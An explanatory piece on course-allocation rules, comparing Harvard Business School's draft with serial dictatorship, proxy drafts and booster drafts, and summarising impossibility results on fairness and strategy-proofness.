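Many Harvard students missed out on their favourite course because of strategic ranking. The natural remedy is a rule that gives students no reason to rank strategically, such as random serial dictatorship, which gives each student all ten courses in a single turn. If HBS switched to it, nobody would need a trial run to guess which courses will fill.

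The switch would also end the missed trades, because in any possible swap, the student who chose first would already have taken the course they wanted from the other student.

HBS would have few other strategy-proof rules to choose from, since theorists have shown that essentially only dictatorships are both strategy-proof and free of missed trades. Some universities already use a dictatorship. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (Bissias, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the University of Massachusetts Amherst enrols students by a serial dictatorship based on seniority, in which doctoral students go first, followed by master's students and then final-year undergraduates.

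But on the Harvard data, serial dictatorship does worse than the draft on most measures, even though students gamed the draft.

### The Harvard class under serial dictatorship

Budish and Cantillon compared the draft with a simulated serial dictatorship. They used the lists students submitted in July 2005 for the draft and the students' constructed true rankings for the dictatorship, because honesty is the best strategy under that rule. The table shows the results from their 2010 working paper and the results from the published article's web appendix, which were revised to correct for changes in students' tastes.

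| Outcome | Draft, 2010 | Serial dictatorship, 2010 | Draft, revised | Serial dictatorship, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received favourite course | 60% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| Average rank of ten courses | 8.35 | 8.94 | 7.99 | 8.74 |
| Received all ten favourites | about 1% | 29% | 2% | 30% |

Serial dictatorship produces far more perfect schedules than the draft, but also many more bad ones. In the working paper, over 17 per cent of students under serial dictatorship got courses with an average rank worse than 12, compared with 1 per cent under the draft. In a class of 916, that is more than 150 students instead of about nine.

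The average student gets about 6.5 of their ten favourite courses under both the draft and serial dictatorship. But serial dictatorship concentrates the favourites among students with lucky lottery numbers, and the others have to take courses far down their lists. Under serial dictatorship, students receive an average of 1.30 courses that they ranked below fifteenth, twice as many as under the draft.

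In the revised figures, gaming worsened the average rank by 0.33 relative to an honest draft. Serial dictatorship, the proposed remedy, would have worsened it by 1.08, about three times as much.

The constructed rankings probably favour the draft a little, because they rely partly on the July lists and so may overstate how much students wanted the popular courses the draft gave them. But Budish and Cantillon found the same pattern in their simulated class, whose true preferences they knew. In that class, 29.8 per cent of students received their favourite course under serial dictatorship, compared with 86.5 per cent in a draft with exaggerated lists.

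### Callousness

Budish and Cantillon trace these results to what they call callousness. A rule is callous if it gives lucky participants their late choices before unlucky ones have made their early choices. Under serial dictatorship, a student near the front of the order may gain little by taking the last seat in their tenth-favourite course, at a large loss to a student further back who wants that course most.

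Their example has two students, a and b, who each take two of four courses, and each course has one seat. Each student is equally likely to have any ranking, whatever the other's ranking is, and both choose honestly.

If the students pick in the order a, a, b, b (a serial dictatorship), a gets their first and second choices, an average rank of 1.5. The two courses left are random relative to b's preferences, so b's average rank is 2.5 and b gets their favourite half the time.

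In the snake order a, b, b, a, student a takes only their favourite before b chooses. The result for b depends on which course that is:

- A quarter of the time it is b's favourite, and b gets their second and third choices.
- A quarter of the time it is b's second choice, and b gets their first and third.
- Half the time it is neither, and b gets their first and second.

Student b's average rank is therefore 1.875, and b gets their favourite three-quarters of the time. The course left for a is equally likely to be a's second, third or fourth choice, so a's average rank is 2.0.

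| Picking order | Average rank, a | Average rank, b | Average rank, both | Chance of favourite, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, b, b | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| a, b, b, a | 2.0 | 1.875 | 1.9375 | 0.875 |
| a, b, a, b | 1.67 | 2.19 | 1.93 | 0.875 |

Compared with the snake order, a, a, b, b improves a's average rank by 0.5 and worsens b's by 0.625.

The last row applies a formula from *A Social Welfare Optimal Sequential Allocation Procedure* to the same example. That paper proves that strict alternation gives two participants the highest expected total when their rankings are independent and each step down a ranking lowers an item's value by the same amount. The linear order does very slightly better than the snake order overall, although b does worse under it. Most of the improvement over serial dictatorship therefore comes from taking turns, and reversing the order mainly evens out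 the results.

### Why more courses make the gap wider

Budish and Cantillon extend the example to S students who take m courses each, with Sm courses of one seat apiece. In the draft, the student in position j makes their first choice after j − 1 courses have gone. The chance that their favourite has gone is (j − 1)/(Sm). Under serial dictatorship, each earlier student has already taken m courses, so the chance is m(j − 1)/(Sm), or (j − 1)/S. Across the class, j − 1 averages (S − 1)/2, so the expected share of students who get their favourite is:

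- Draft: 1 − (S − 1)/(2Sm)
- Serial dictatorship: 1 − (S − 1)/(2S)

For two students and two courses each, these formulas give 0.875 and 0.75, as in the example. For 900 students and ten courses each, they give 95 per cent and 50 per cent. The number of courses cancels out of the second formula because half of all the courses are gone when a student halfway down the order chooses, however many each student takes. In the draft, with ten courses each, only a twentieth are gone by that student's first turn.

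As the class grows, the share under serial dictatorship falls towards one half, while the share in a ten-course draft falls only towards 95 per cent.

If each student takes only one course, the two formulas are the same, and so are the two rules. This may be why serial dictatorship has a better reputation in school admissions, where each child needs one place. Budish and Cantillon cite research by Parag Pathak in which 60.6 per cent of students got their first-choice school under serial dictatorship and 60.8 per cent under a rival lottery rule.

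The formulas assume that students have unrelated tastes and report them honestly, and that each course has one seat, so they don't predict the Harvard figures. The draft still does better with more realistic course sizes. Budish and Cantillon simulated 1,000 honest students with unrelated tastes, each choosing ten courses from 100 courses with 100 seats each. The average rank of the courses students received was 5.72 under the draft and 6.45 under serial dictatorship, and the best possible average was 5.5.

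Ordering students by seniority may soften the problem, since a student who chooses late one year moves up the next, but *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (2024) warns that such a rule can lead to significant envy between students. HBS students cannot catch up in a later year, because a single lottery covers all their electives.

### Why students lose even if they don't mind risk

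Serial dictatorship is a bigger gamble than the draft, and it also gives students a worse result on average. Even a student who is neutral towards risk, and so judges a gamble by its average value, would prefer the draft.

In the earlier case, everyone prefers the same four popular courses, each with seats for half the class, and demand is spread evenly among them. Suppose each student takes four courses and values the popular ones at 10, 8, 6 and 4, in order of preference, and any other course at 1.

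In the draft, every student gets their two favourite courses and two ordinary ones, worth 20 in total. Under serial dictatorship, the first half of the class takes all four popular courses, worth 28 in total, and the second half gets four ordinary ones, worth 4, so the average is 16.

Students get two popular courses on average under both rules. But under the strategy-proof rule, a lucky student gains their third and fourth choices, while an unlucky student loses their first and second. Budish and Cantillon describe this kind of lottery as "win a little, lose a lot". Students who dislike risk have a further reason to avoid one.

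Honesty is an equilibrium under both rules here, so gaming does not explain the difference between them. The same is true whenever students agree on which courses belong in each tier and demand is even within each tier. Budish and Cantillon prove in the web appendix that in all such cases, if preferences are additive, no risk-neutral or risk-averse student does better under a callous rule than under one that gives everybody an nth choice before anybody gets an (n+1)th.

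A rule that gives students roughly equal turns also tends to raise their average welfare, because early choices are worth more than late ones. The published article emphasizes this link between fairness and welfare.

### Efficiency before and after the lottery

The argument for switching relied on the absence of missed trades, which is a test of ex-post efficiency, or efficiency after the lottery.

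A rule is efficient before the lottery, or ex-ante efficient, if no other way of allocating courses, including by lot, would improve some students' prospects without worsening anyone's. A rule that sometimes leaves missed trades fails this test, since carrying out those trades would improve students' prospects. The test is stricter than requiring no missed trades, because a rule can meet that requirement and still not be ex-ante efficient.

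Serial dictatorship serves students worse than the draft in the example with four popular courses. After the lottery, the second half of the class can't gain unless the first half gives something up. But before the lottery, every student would do better on average with the draft's certain 20 than with an even chance of 28 or 4.

The two tests can rank the rules in opposite ways. Suppose the draft goes slightly wrong and gives each student their first and third choices among the popular courses, plus two ordinary courses, for a total value of 18. This allocation is inefficient because students could trade until everyone had their second choice instead of their third. Serial dictatorship leaves no such trades, but students average only 16 under it. Before the lottery, a risk-neutral student would still choose the draft.

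Similarly, judging the rules by missed trades would have favoured the one that served most Harvard students worse. In the working paper's Harvard data, students could have exchanged about 15 per cent of seats after the draft and none after a serial dictatorship, yet the draft gave most students better prospects.

*Efficiency, Envy and Incentives* (2025) likewise argues that a rule that uses lotteries should be fair and efficient both before and after the draw. Serial dictatorship rules out missed trades only among the items it allocates. In *Paired Course and Dorm Allocation*, Gao (2025) considers a university that runs one serial dictatorship for courses and another for rooms. Each is efficient alone, but students may still gain from trades that involve both courses and rooms.

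### What the comparison assumes about students

Rankings alone can't settle which rule a student would prefer, since one student might care only about getting a perfect schedule and another only about avoiding a terrible one. Budish and Cantillon therefore repeated the comparison under several assumptions, with these results in the working paper:

| Assumption about students | Prefer the draft | Prefer serial dictatorship | Undecided |
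|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive preferences only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Additive preferences, neutral towards risk | 26% | 0% | 74% |
| Average rank matters, any attitude to risk | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Average rank matters, averse to risk | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| Average rank matters, neutral towards risk | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Lexicographic preferences | 75% | 25% | 0% |

The draft's advantage is similar whether students care equally about every step down their list or put their favourite course above everything else. In the web appendix's three alternative treatments of the data, 81 to 93 per cent of students prefer the draft in the first case if they are risk-neutral, and 76 to 83 per cent in the second.

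Serial dictatorship is the better choice only for students who want a perfect schedule very much. On the revised figures, switching to it raises the chance of a perfect schedule by 27.5 percentage points but worsens the ten courses' ranks by a total of 7.5 places. To justify the switch for an average student, a perfect schedule would have to be worth about 27 places more than the ranks of its courses suggest, or nearly three places per course.

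Comparing the rules for the class as a whole also requires weighing one student's gain against another's loss. Budish and Cantillon do this by adding up the students' welfare, which they liken to asking which rule someone would choose before knowing which student they would be. On average, students get their top course more often under the draft, and they get more of their top two, top three, and so on. Total welfare is therefore higher under the draft whatever each rank is worth, as long as a given rank is worth the same to every student.

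These assumptions all rule out courses that are valuable only when taken together. A student who needs four particular courses together might reasonably prefer one chance at all of them. Budish and Cantillon think such cases matter less at HBS because the school designs its electives to avoid overlap and interdependence.

### What strategy-proofness offers

The simulation compares only the schedules students receive, not the time they spend studying demand and revising their lists, which a strategy-proof rule would save. Under such a rule, HBS could advise students to rank courses in the order they like them. That advice would be right whatever their classmates did, whereas in 2005 the trial run misled some students about which courses would fill.

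A strategy-proof rule also protects students who don't know how to game the system or don't want to. Under serial dictatorship, though, an honest student with a bad lottery number can still get a very poor schedule.

Schools can also learn more from honest lists. If HBS had used the July 2005 lists to decide where to add seats, it could have expanded the two most popular courses too much and neglected others, because many students who put one of those two first really preferred another course.

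However, students can still submit inaccurate lists under a strategy-proof rule, because they can make mistakes even when they have no reason to lie. Budish and a colleague found in an experiment that such mistakes noticeably harmed the performance of a new course-allocation rule, though students reported their preferences well enough for the rule to bring benefits. The results persuaded the Wharton School to adopt the rule. Mistakes may be less of a problem under serial dictatorship, because a ranking list requires less detailed preferences than the new rule does.

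Budish and Cantillon accept the case for strategy-proofness but conclude that HBS would have been wrong to insist on it regardless of the harm to students. *Constrained Serial Dictatorships Can Be Fair* explores giving late choosers more items, which might reduce that harm at another school or an employer. HBS can't do this because every student needs ten courses' worth of credits.

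## Why a fair draft cannot be fully strategy-proof

Serial dictatorship is strategy-proof but can leave unlucky students with very poor schedules. A draft treats those students better but rewards some students for misranking courses. Economists have looked for a rule with neither fault by defining fairness precisely and checking which rules meet the definition. They have proved that no rule can give a sports league everything it wants. A school like HBS has few options left, and they are unattractive.

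### Four properties of a draft

Coreno and Balbuzanov study a linear draft in which teams submit rankings and, on each turn, a team gets its highest-ranked player still available. They assume only that teams can compare bundles player by player. If a team can match each of a rival's players with a different player of its own whom it likes at least as much, it certainly likes its own bundle at least as much as the rival's. If it can't, Coreno and Balbuzanov count it as envying the rival, because it might prefer the rival's bundle, depending on how much it values each player.

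Suppose three teams choose from four players in the order A, B, C, A:

- Team A ranks the players 1, 2, 3, 4.
- Team B ranks them 3, 4, 2, 1.
- Team C ranks them 1, 4, 3, 2.

A takes 1, B takes 3, C takes 4 and A takes 2. The result is consistent with all four properties that Coreno and Balbuzanov use to describe a draft:

| Property | What it requires | In this draft |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for priority | No team envies a team that comes after it in the order | A likes 1 and 2 better than 3 or 4, and B likes 3 better than 4 |
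| Envy-freeness up to one object | Any envy of a rival ends once some single player leaves the rival's bundle | C envies A because of player 1, but likes 4 better than 2 |
| Non-wastefulness | Every player goes to some team | All four players have a team |
| Resource monotonicity | Adding players to the pool leaves no team worse off | Without player 3, A would get only 1, B would get 4 and C would get 2, so all three teams gain from his presence |

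Leagues care most about respect for priority, which gives weak teams an advantage, and envy-freeness up to one object, which limits that advantage. Resource monotonicity matters more in other settings. It ensures that a university can add a course without making any student worse off and that no heir gains by destroying part of an estate.

Non-wastefulness is a small burden on an NBA team, because the team doesn't have to sign the players it drafts. Teams in the Australian Football League must sign the players they pick, so they sometimes pass on a pick. In the 2016 rookie draft, the Greater Western Sydney Giants stopped picking after two of the nine rounds. Coreno and Balbuzanov cover such leagues by adding two conditions: no team receives a player it doesn't want, and a team's result stays the same if it shortens its list without dropping anyone it would have received.

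### Why removing one player ends the envy

Suppose one team picks players a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, in that order, and a team behind it picks b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. The second team may envy the first because of a₁, but it would not envy the first team's other players. It chose b₁ while a₂ was still available, so it prefers b₁ to a₂. For the same reason, it prefers b₂ to a₃, b₃ to a₄, and so on.

This proof works for any order in which every team picks once per round, including a snake order. It also requires the envious team to choose sincerely, but the rival can choose in any way. A sincere team therefore never envies a rival by more than one player, even if its rivals game the draft.

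The proof assumes that each item is unique, but several students can take the same course. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns, Ana first, until each has three courses. Venture Capital and Negotiation have one seat each, and the other courses have plenty. Ana's top three, in order, are Venture Capital, Negotiation and History. Ben's top five are Venture Capital, History, Negotiation, Tax and Marketing. Ana gets her top three, while Ben gets History, Tax and Marketing. Even without Venture Capital, Ana has Negotiation and History, which Ben may prefer to his own three courses. The guarantee is therefore only approximate at a school like HBS.

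### The only rule with all four properties

Coreno and Balbuzanov prove that the linear draft is the only rule with all four properties. Their argument adds the players to the pool one at a time, in the order in which the draft would assign them. In the example with three teams, that order is 1, 3, 4, 2:

- With only player 1 in the pool, some team must get him, and priority gives him to A.
- When player 3 joins, A must keep player 1, or the larger pool would have made A worse off. If A also got 3, it would have two players and the others none, which is too much envy. If C got 3, B would envy a team behind it. Player 3 therefore goes to B.
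- When player 4 joins, A and B must keep what they have. A second player for A would put it two ahead of C, and a second player for B would put it ahead of A. Player 4 therefore goes to C.
- When player 2 joins, he must go to A, or a team behind A would have more players than A does.

This is exactly the draft's result, and the same steps work for any number of teams and players.

If a league drops one of the properties, other rules become possible. For example, the snake draft has every property except respect for priority. If A and B both rank four players 1, 2, 3, 4 and pick in the order A, B, B, A, then A gets 1 and 4 and might prefer B's 2 and 3. This isn't a problem for HBS, because it doesn't want to favour anyone.

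Serial dictatorship respects priority and leaves no wanted player unpicked, but it fails envy-freeness up to one object. Coreno and Balbuzanov use the 2003 NBA draft to show why that matters. LeBron James, Dwyane Wade and Chris Bosh joined different teams that year and became teammates in Miami in 2010. They reached the NBA Finals in all four of their seasons together and won two championships. Under a serial dictatorship, Cleveland could have taken more than one of them in 2003, and its rivals would still have envied its picks even with James removed. The rookies might have needed a few years to dominate the league, but a single turn would have made a weak team very strong. Coreno and Balbuzanov add that such a prize could have tempted many teams to lose on purpose.

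### What the impossibility theorems assume

The earliest theorems don't mention fairness. Coreno and Balbuzanov summarise results by Pápai, by Ehlers and Klaus, and by Hatfield, who each started from three requirements:

- The rule is strategy-proof.
- It is efficient, in a sense that varies from one paper to the next.
- It is non-bossy, which means that no participant can change what others receive without changing their own bundle.

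The only rules that meet all three are sequential dictatorships, in which participants take turns choosing a whole bundle and earlier choices may determine who goes next. A further requirement, such as treating all items alike whatever their names, leaves only serial dictatorships, in which the order is fixed.

Coreno and Balbuzanov add a fairness requirement and weaken the strategy-proofness requirement. They call a rule weakly strategy-proof if no one can ever misreport to get a bundle that is better player by player. Their first impossibility theorem is that no weakly strategy-proof rule can respect a priority, be envy-free up to one object and be non-wasteful at once.

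Two teams and three players are enough to see why. Suppose A has priority. The rule must then give A two players and B one. A must get the player it ranks first, or it would envy B. B must not get the player it ranks last, because it would then prefer either of A's players to its own. These requirements settle the result for two of the following pairs of reports and leave two possibilities for the third:

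| A reports | B reports | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 1 and 3, or 1 and 2 | 2, or 3 |

Now suppose A's true ranking is 1, 2, 3 and B's is 2, 3, 1. One of the teams will always have a reason to lie. If A gets players 1 and 3 when both teams report honestly, as it would in a draft, A can report 2, 1, 3 and get 1 and 2. If A gets 1 and 2 when both report honestly, B gets 3, but B can report 2, 1, 3 and get 2 instead.

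The second theorem drops the priority requirement, so it also covers the snake draft, but it requires efficiency instead of the weaker condition of non-wastefulness. A rule is efficient here if no other allocation is at least as good for every team, comparing player by player, and better for some team. Coreno and Balbuzanov prove that no efficient rule is both weakly strategy-proof and envy-free up to one object.

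### Why picks must be consecutive

Chernulich and Yenmez (2026) similarly show in *Who Picks First?* that a picking order is strategy-proof only if each participant's picks are consecutive, even when some participants get more items than others. If a rival picks between a team's two turns, then under some rankings of the players the team gains by taking a contested player first and its favourite later.

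Envy-freeness up to one object requires participants to take turns. If everyone ranks the items identically, a participant whose first pick comes after a rival's second will envy the rival even if the rival's best item is removed. Everyone must therefore make a first pick before anyone makes a second, and so on through the rounds. If two or more participants receive more than one item, at least one of them can't make all their picks consecutively.

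The conflict disappears if at most one participant gets more than one item. With two teams and three players, for example, B could choose one player first and A could take the other two. Neither team can gain by lying, and neither envies the other by more than one player. The only property lost is respect for priority, because A gets more players but may still envy B for taking its favourite.

Rules without a fixed picking order might still be both fair and strategy-proof. For two participants who each receive at least two items, Chernulich and Yenmez prove that no weakly strategy-proof rule is envy-free up to one object if it also hands out everything and ignores the items' names. They leave the question open for three or more participants when everyone receives at least two items, as HBS students do. A fully strategy-proof rule of this kind would have to be bossy and, by Coreno and Balbuzanov's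 second theorem, inefficient. These proofs treat every item as unique, so they don't apply directly to courses with hundreds of seats. But a bigger class doesn't remove the incentive to misrank courses in the Harvard draft, so extra seats are unlikely to solve the problem.

### Giving up efficiency: the booster draft

In *Booster draft mechanisms for multi-object assignment*, Caspari (2026) proposes a rule that is strategy-proof but not efficient. The organiser sorts the items into groups called boosters, a term from card-game tournaments. Each group has as many items as there are participants, and everyone takes one item from each group. A participant's choice in one group doesn't affect what they can get in another, so each group works like a one-round draft and honesty is always the best strategy.

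Suppose four courses have one seat each, and students choose one course from Venture Capital and Tax and another from Negotiation and History. Ana ranks the courses Venture Capital, Tax, Negotiation, History. Ben ranks them Negotiation, History, Venture Capital, Tax. If Ana chooses first from the first pair and Ben chooses first from the second, Ana gets Venture Capital and History, and Ben gets Negotiation and Tax. Each gets their first and last choices. If they swapped History and Tax, both would have their top two. The organiser could let them trade afterwards, but students would then have a reason to take courses just to trade them.

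The booster draft is also less fair when people receive many items. Chernulich and Yenmez describe a weaker guarantee that holds if the picking order reverses from one group to the next. When each person receives ten items, someone may still envy a rival's bundle until the five best items are removed from that bundle and the five worst from their own.

The choice of groups makes a large difference. Caspari (2020), in *Booster Draft Mechanism for Multi-Object Assignment*, studied the assignment of teaching positions to graduate students and found that well-chosen groups made the result fair and efficient as well as strategy-proof. HBS electives have no obvious grouping. A student who wanted several finance courses would do badly if the school put those courses in one group.

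| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Linear draft | Strategy-proofness |
| Snake draft | Strategy-proofness and respect for priority |
| Serial dictatorship | Envy-freeness up to one object |
| Booster draft | Efficiency, and often envy-freeness up to one object |
| Handing out nothing | Non-wastefulness |

### How much a manipulator can gain

Xiao and Ling's result means that when everyone else picks sincerely, a participant with additive preferences can at most double the value of its bundle by gaming the draft.

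Tao and Yang (2023), in *Fair and Almost Truthful Mechanisms for Additive Valuations and Beyond*, measure how much people can gain by gaming a rule with the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which anyone could multiply the value of their bundle by lying. The ratio is 1 for a strategy-proof rule and 2 for a linear draft. They prove that it is at least 1.5 for every rule that is envy-free up to one object. Replacing the draft with another rule that is fair in this sense could therefore cut the largest possible gain from 100 to 50 per cent at best, and their results don't establish whether any such rule would reduce it at all.

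Typical gains are probably much smaller. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, a 2025 paper on groups that misreport together, notes that the ratio is highest when participants value every item at either one or zero. Few students or teams value things this way.

However, the limit of 2 depends on additive preferences. If items have diminishing returns, Tao and Yang's limit for a version of the draft rises to the number of participants. If the values of items multiply, so that one poor item lowers the value of the whole bundle, the possible gains have no limit under any rule that keeps even a fraction of this kind of fairness.

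### Fairness when everyone is strategic

If participants submit their lists in advance and all play strategically, the result may be less fair than an honest draft. But *Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2021) reported that every pure Nash equilibrium of a linear draft was still envy-free up to one object by the participants' true preferences. An equilibrium is pure if no one chooses a list at random.

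The claim was wrong. In October 2026, five of the six authors and Haris Aziz published a counterexample. Coreno and Balbuzanov mentioned the claim in their April 2026 paper, and Chernulich and Yenmez still repeated it in November, but neither paper's results depend on it.

The counterexample, from Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin*, has three teams and eight players. The order is A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B. Teams A and C value every player equally. Team B values a, b and c at 8 each, x, y and z at 5 each, and p and q at 2 each. The teams submit these lists:

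- Team A: a, b, c, x, y, z, p, q
- Team B: x, y, z, a, b, c, p, q
- Team C: p, x, y, q, z, a, b, c

A gets a, b and c, B gets x, y and z, and C gets p and q. B values its own players at a total of 15 and any two of A's at a total of 16, so it would still envy A if A lost any one player. But B can't do better by submitting a different list. If it asks for b first, A takes c, the other teams take two of x, y and z, and B ends up with players worth 8, 5 and 2, again a total of 15.

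If B had submitted an honest list, B would still have got 15, and A would have got a, c and z. B would value A's items at 21, or 13 without one of the best two. Because 13 is less than B's own 15, there would have been no excess envy. Misreporting therefore lost B the fairness guarantee without raising B's total.

A weaker guarantee still holds in any pure equilibrium: each participant values their own bundle at least half as much as any rival's bundle with its best item removed. Adding one more item would also give each participant at least an equal share of the total, by their own valuation. Both guarantees also hold for snake orders, and for any participant whose list is a best response, even if the others play badly. The correction also includes examples in which a participant's bundle is worth only about two-thirds as much to them as a rival's without its best item, so no higher guarantee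 can hold for every equilibrium. The rivals in these examples don't care which items they get, which is unusual, so most equilibria may be fairer.

### Honesty as protection against the worst case

Coreno and Balbuzanov also prove that drafts are maxmin strategy-proof, which means that, with additive preferences, no false list has a better worst-case result than the true one. Chernulich and Yenmez extend this result to every picking order, including the snake order.

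Suppose a team picks first and fourth. Only three players have been taken before its second turn, so a team that ranks players honestly gets its first choice and, at worst, its fourth. If all its rivals share its ranking, no false list can get it a better pair, and one may get it a worse pair.

Take a team A that values four players at 10, 7, 6 and 2 and picks in the order A, B, B, A. The value of A's two players depends on what it does and what B wants:

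| What A knows about B | A is honest | A takes player 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12, 16 or 17 | 9, 13 or 17 |
| B ranks player 1 last | 12, 16 or 17 | 17 |

When A knows nothing, honesty gives A a better worst case than lying and the same best case. Troyan and Morrill call a profitable manipulation obvious if its worst case is better than the worst case of honesty, or its best case is better than the best case of honesty. No manipulation of a draft is obvious in this sense. Lying can't improve the best case, because an honest participant's best case is already to get all their favourites.

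Coreno and Balbuzanov conclude that a profitable manipulation is neither obvious nor easy to find. The second claim is doubtful, because Harvard students found some in 2005. Chernulich and Yenmez point out that one false list can help a student against many different lists from classmates, so the student doesn't need to know exactly what they want.

A false list can carry no risk even when it is submitted before the lottery that sets the picking order. In one of the paper's examples, two people, here called Ann and Bob, share five items. The lottery winner picks first and third, and the other person picks second, fourth and fifth. Ann ranks the items a, b, c, d, e, and Bob ranks them a, c, d, b, e. If Ann moves c above b on her list, she still gets a and b when she wins the lottery. When she loses, she gets b, c and e instead of b, d and e, which is better for her because she prefers c to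 d.

### When participants know what is popular

The worst-case argument for honesty assumes that rivals could have any preferences. Once A learns that B ranks player 1 last, A can guarantee 17 by taking player 2 first, while picking honestly yields at most 17.

*It's Not All Black and White*, a 2025 paper on participants who avoid risk, examines how much a participant must know about the others' reports for a manipulation to be safe, meaning that it sometimes helps and never hurts. In a linear draft with at most twice as many items as participants, no manipulation is safe for someone who knows nothing about the others' reports. But knowing just one rival's report can be enough. Suppose a team wants only two players, values them equally, and knows that a certain rival will take one of them but doesn't want the other. If the team takes the contested player first, it is sure of one player it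 wants and may get both. This example depends on the team valuing the two players equally. For teams that are never indifferent between players, the paper shows only that knowing all but one of the rivals' reports can be enough.

NBA teams hide their rankings, so the worst-case argument still has some force for them. It is much weaker at HBS, where the school publishes demand figures before students submit their final lists. The worst case for an honest student is that classmates share the student's ranking. A student whose favourite course never fills can see from the figures that they don't. In Budish and Cantillon's model, the simple manipulation is then safe for that student, whatever the lottery result.

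Cautious students still have reason to rank popular courses honestly against each other, because they can't be sure when each will fill. They can also draw the wrong conclusions from the figures, as some students did from the trial run in 2005.

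## Course-allocation rules that reduce the need for strategy

Economists know of no rule that is efficient, reasonably fair and fully strategy-proof when each student takes several courses. A school can still try to limit how much students lose by reporting their preferences honestly. It can keep the draft and have a computer rank courses strategically for each student, or it can replace turns with prices.

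### The proxy draft

In their 2012 article, Budish and Cantillon design a new draft to reduce the harm that strategic ranking did at Harvard. They call it the proxy draft, and it has four steps:

1. Students submit lists in order of true preference.
2. The computer draws the random order, which settles when each student's turns will come.
3. The computer turns each student's true ranking into the best list for those turns.
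4. It runs the usual snake draft with the new lists.

In the third step, the computer goes down the student's true ranking from the top. It assigns each course to the latest free turn before the course's run-out time, and skips the course if none is left. It stops when every turn has a course.

Suppose two students each need three courses, and both rank History first, Negotiation second, Venture Capital third and Tax fourth. One student is a tenth of the way down the random order and the other is four-fifths of the way down.

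| Course, in order of preference | Run-out time | Student with turns at 0.1, 1.9 and 2.1 | Student with turns at 0.8, 1.2 and 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2.5 | Turn at 2.1 | Turn at 1.2 |
| Negotiation | 2.0 | Turn at 1.9 | Turn at 0.8 |
| Venture Capital | 0.6 | Turn at 0.1 | Skipped |
| Tax | Never | Not needed | Turn at 2.8 |

The computer submits Venture Capital, Negotiation and History, in that order, for the first student, who gets all three. With an honest list, this student would have used the turn at 0.1 on History and found Venture Capital full later. The second student's first turn comes too late for Venture Capital, so the computer submits Negotiation, History and Tax.

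Budish and Cantillon prove that this procedure gives each student the best schedule their turns allow. When the computer skips a course, the student could get it only by losing one they like better. Under responsive preferences that exchange is never worthwhile. The procedure therefore requires only the student's ranking, and not how much they value each course or how they feel about risk, because the lottery is already over.

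In a large class, one student's ranking hardly affects when courses run out, so the computer will find the best schedule available to that student according to the submitted ranking. Submitting a false ranking therefore cannot improve the schedule and may make it worse. This argument holds only approximately in a small class, where a student might gain by changing when courses run out.

The computer also has to predict the run-out times, which depend on the lists it is writing. Budish and Cantillon first run an ordinary draft with honest lists and note when each course fills. They then work out each student's best list for those times, run the draft again, and repeat until the times stop changing. If the times don't settle, Budish and Cantillon change them slightly at random and continue. On the Harvard data, they always reached a stable set of times, usually within a few tries.

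After the proxy draft, no two students would both gain by swapping one course for another. Suppose Ana has Negotiation and would prefer History, while Ben has History and would prefer Negotiation. If History had still had a seat when Ana got Negotiation, the computer would have taken History for her, so History must have filled before Negotiation. The same reasoning about Ben shows that Negotiation filled before History, but both cannot be true.

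But popular courses still fill early, because the computer ranks them strategically for everyone. In the earlier four-course example, the computer would list course 1 first for every member of group B whose first turn came early enough. Groups A and C would still miss course 1 a third of the time, as they did when group B's members gamed the draft themselves.

Budish and Cantillon simulated the proxy draft with 100 random orders of the Harvard students and compared it with an honest draft and with the draft as students actually played it. The results fall between the two:

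| Assumption about students | Prefer honest draft to proxy | Prefer proxy to honest draft | Prefer proxy to actual draft | Prefer actual draft to proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive preferences only | 29% | 23% | 21% | 4% |
| Average rank matters, neutral towards risk | 56% | 43% | 60% | 39% |
| Lexicographic preferences | 62% | 38% | 63% | 37% |

The honest draft isn't a realistic option because students have reason to misreport their preferences, so the comparison with the actual draft matters more. The proxy draft does better than the actual draft overall, though nearly four in ten students would do worse under it on either of the last two assumptions. Some of them presumably gamed the actual draft well and would lose that advantage.

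HBS has given no public sign of adopting the proxy draft, and in 2023 it still published the demand figures that a proxy would make unnecessary.

### A Canadian university's version of the draft

Quest University Canada, a small liberal arts university in British Columbia, adapted the Harvard draft in 2013 and considered adding a proxy. Quest students took one course a month, in classes of at most twenty. Under the old system, registration opened at 4.30 p.m., and students signed up for all four of the semester's courses with one click. *The Quest Draft* (Hoshino and Raible-Clark, 2014) reports that the most popular courses were often full by 4.31. The old system was a serial dictatorship that favoured students who found the fastest wireless connection on campus.

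The two authors, a teacher and an undergraduate at Quest, replaced it with a four-round draft. Each student submitted a list of twenty courses, and the program took 1.6 seconds to make 2,200 choices for 550 students. The university first used the draft in November 2013.

Hoshino and Raible-Clark changed the snake order so that each student had one turn in each quarter of the order. With eight students, A to H, the rounds went as follows:

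| Round | Order |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |
| 2 | H, G, F, E, D, C, B, A |
| 3 | E, F, G, H, A, B, C, D |
| 4 | D, C, B, A, H, G, F, E |

Student A chooses first, eighth, fifth and fourth. In a plain snake order, A would choose first, eighth, first and eighth, while D and E would always choose in the middle. The draft was fairer only within each year, because at the administration's request, fourth-year students made all their choices before third-years made any, and so on down the years.

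Students could also attach conditions to their lists. About half limited how many courses they would take from a group, such as no more than two of five. A few asked for two language courses together or neither. If the program gave a student the first of a pair and the second then filled, it went back to the point where it had assigned the first, removed both from the student's list and continued from there. It had to do this only three times.

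Students had avoided less popular courses because the university might cancel them after registration, when only unwanted seats were left elsewhere. To fix this, Quest cancelled courses with too few takers before finalizing the results, then reran the draft, so students no longer lost out by ranking such a course honestly. The program also looked for courses whose months the university could switch to help students who had nothing available in some month. Two professors agreed to move a course, which made room for 18 first-years. Another 38 students still had one empty month.

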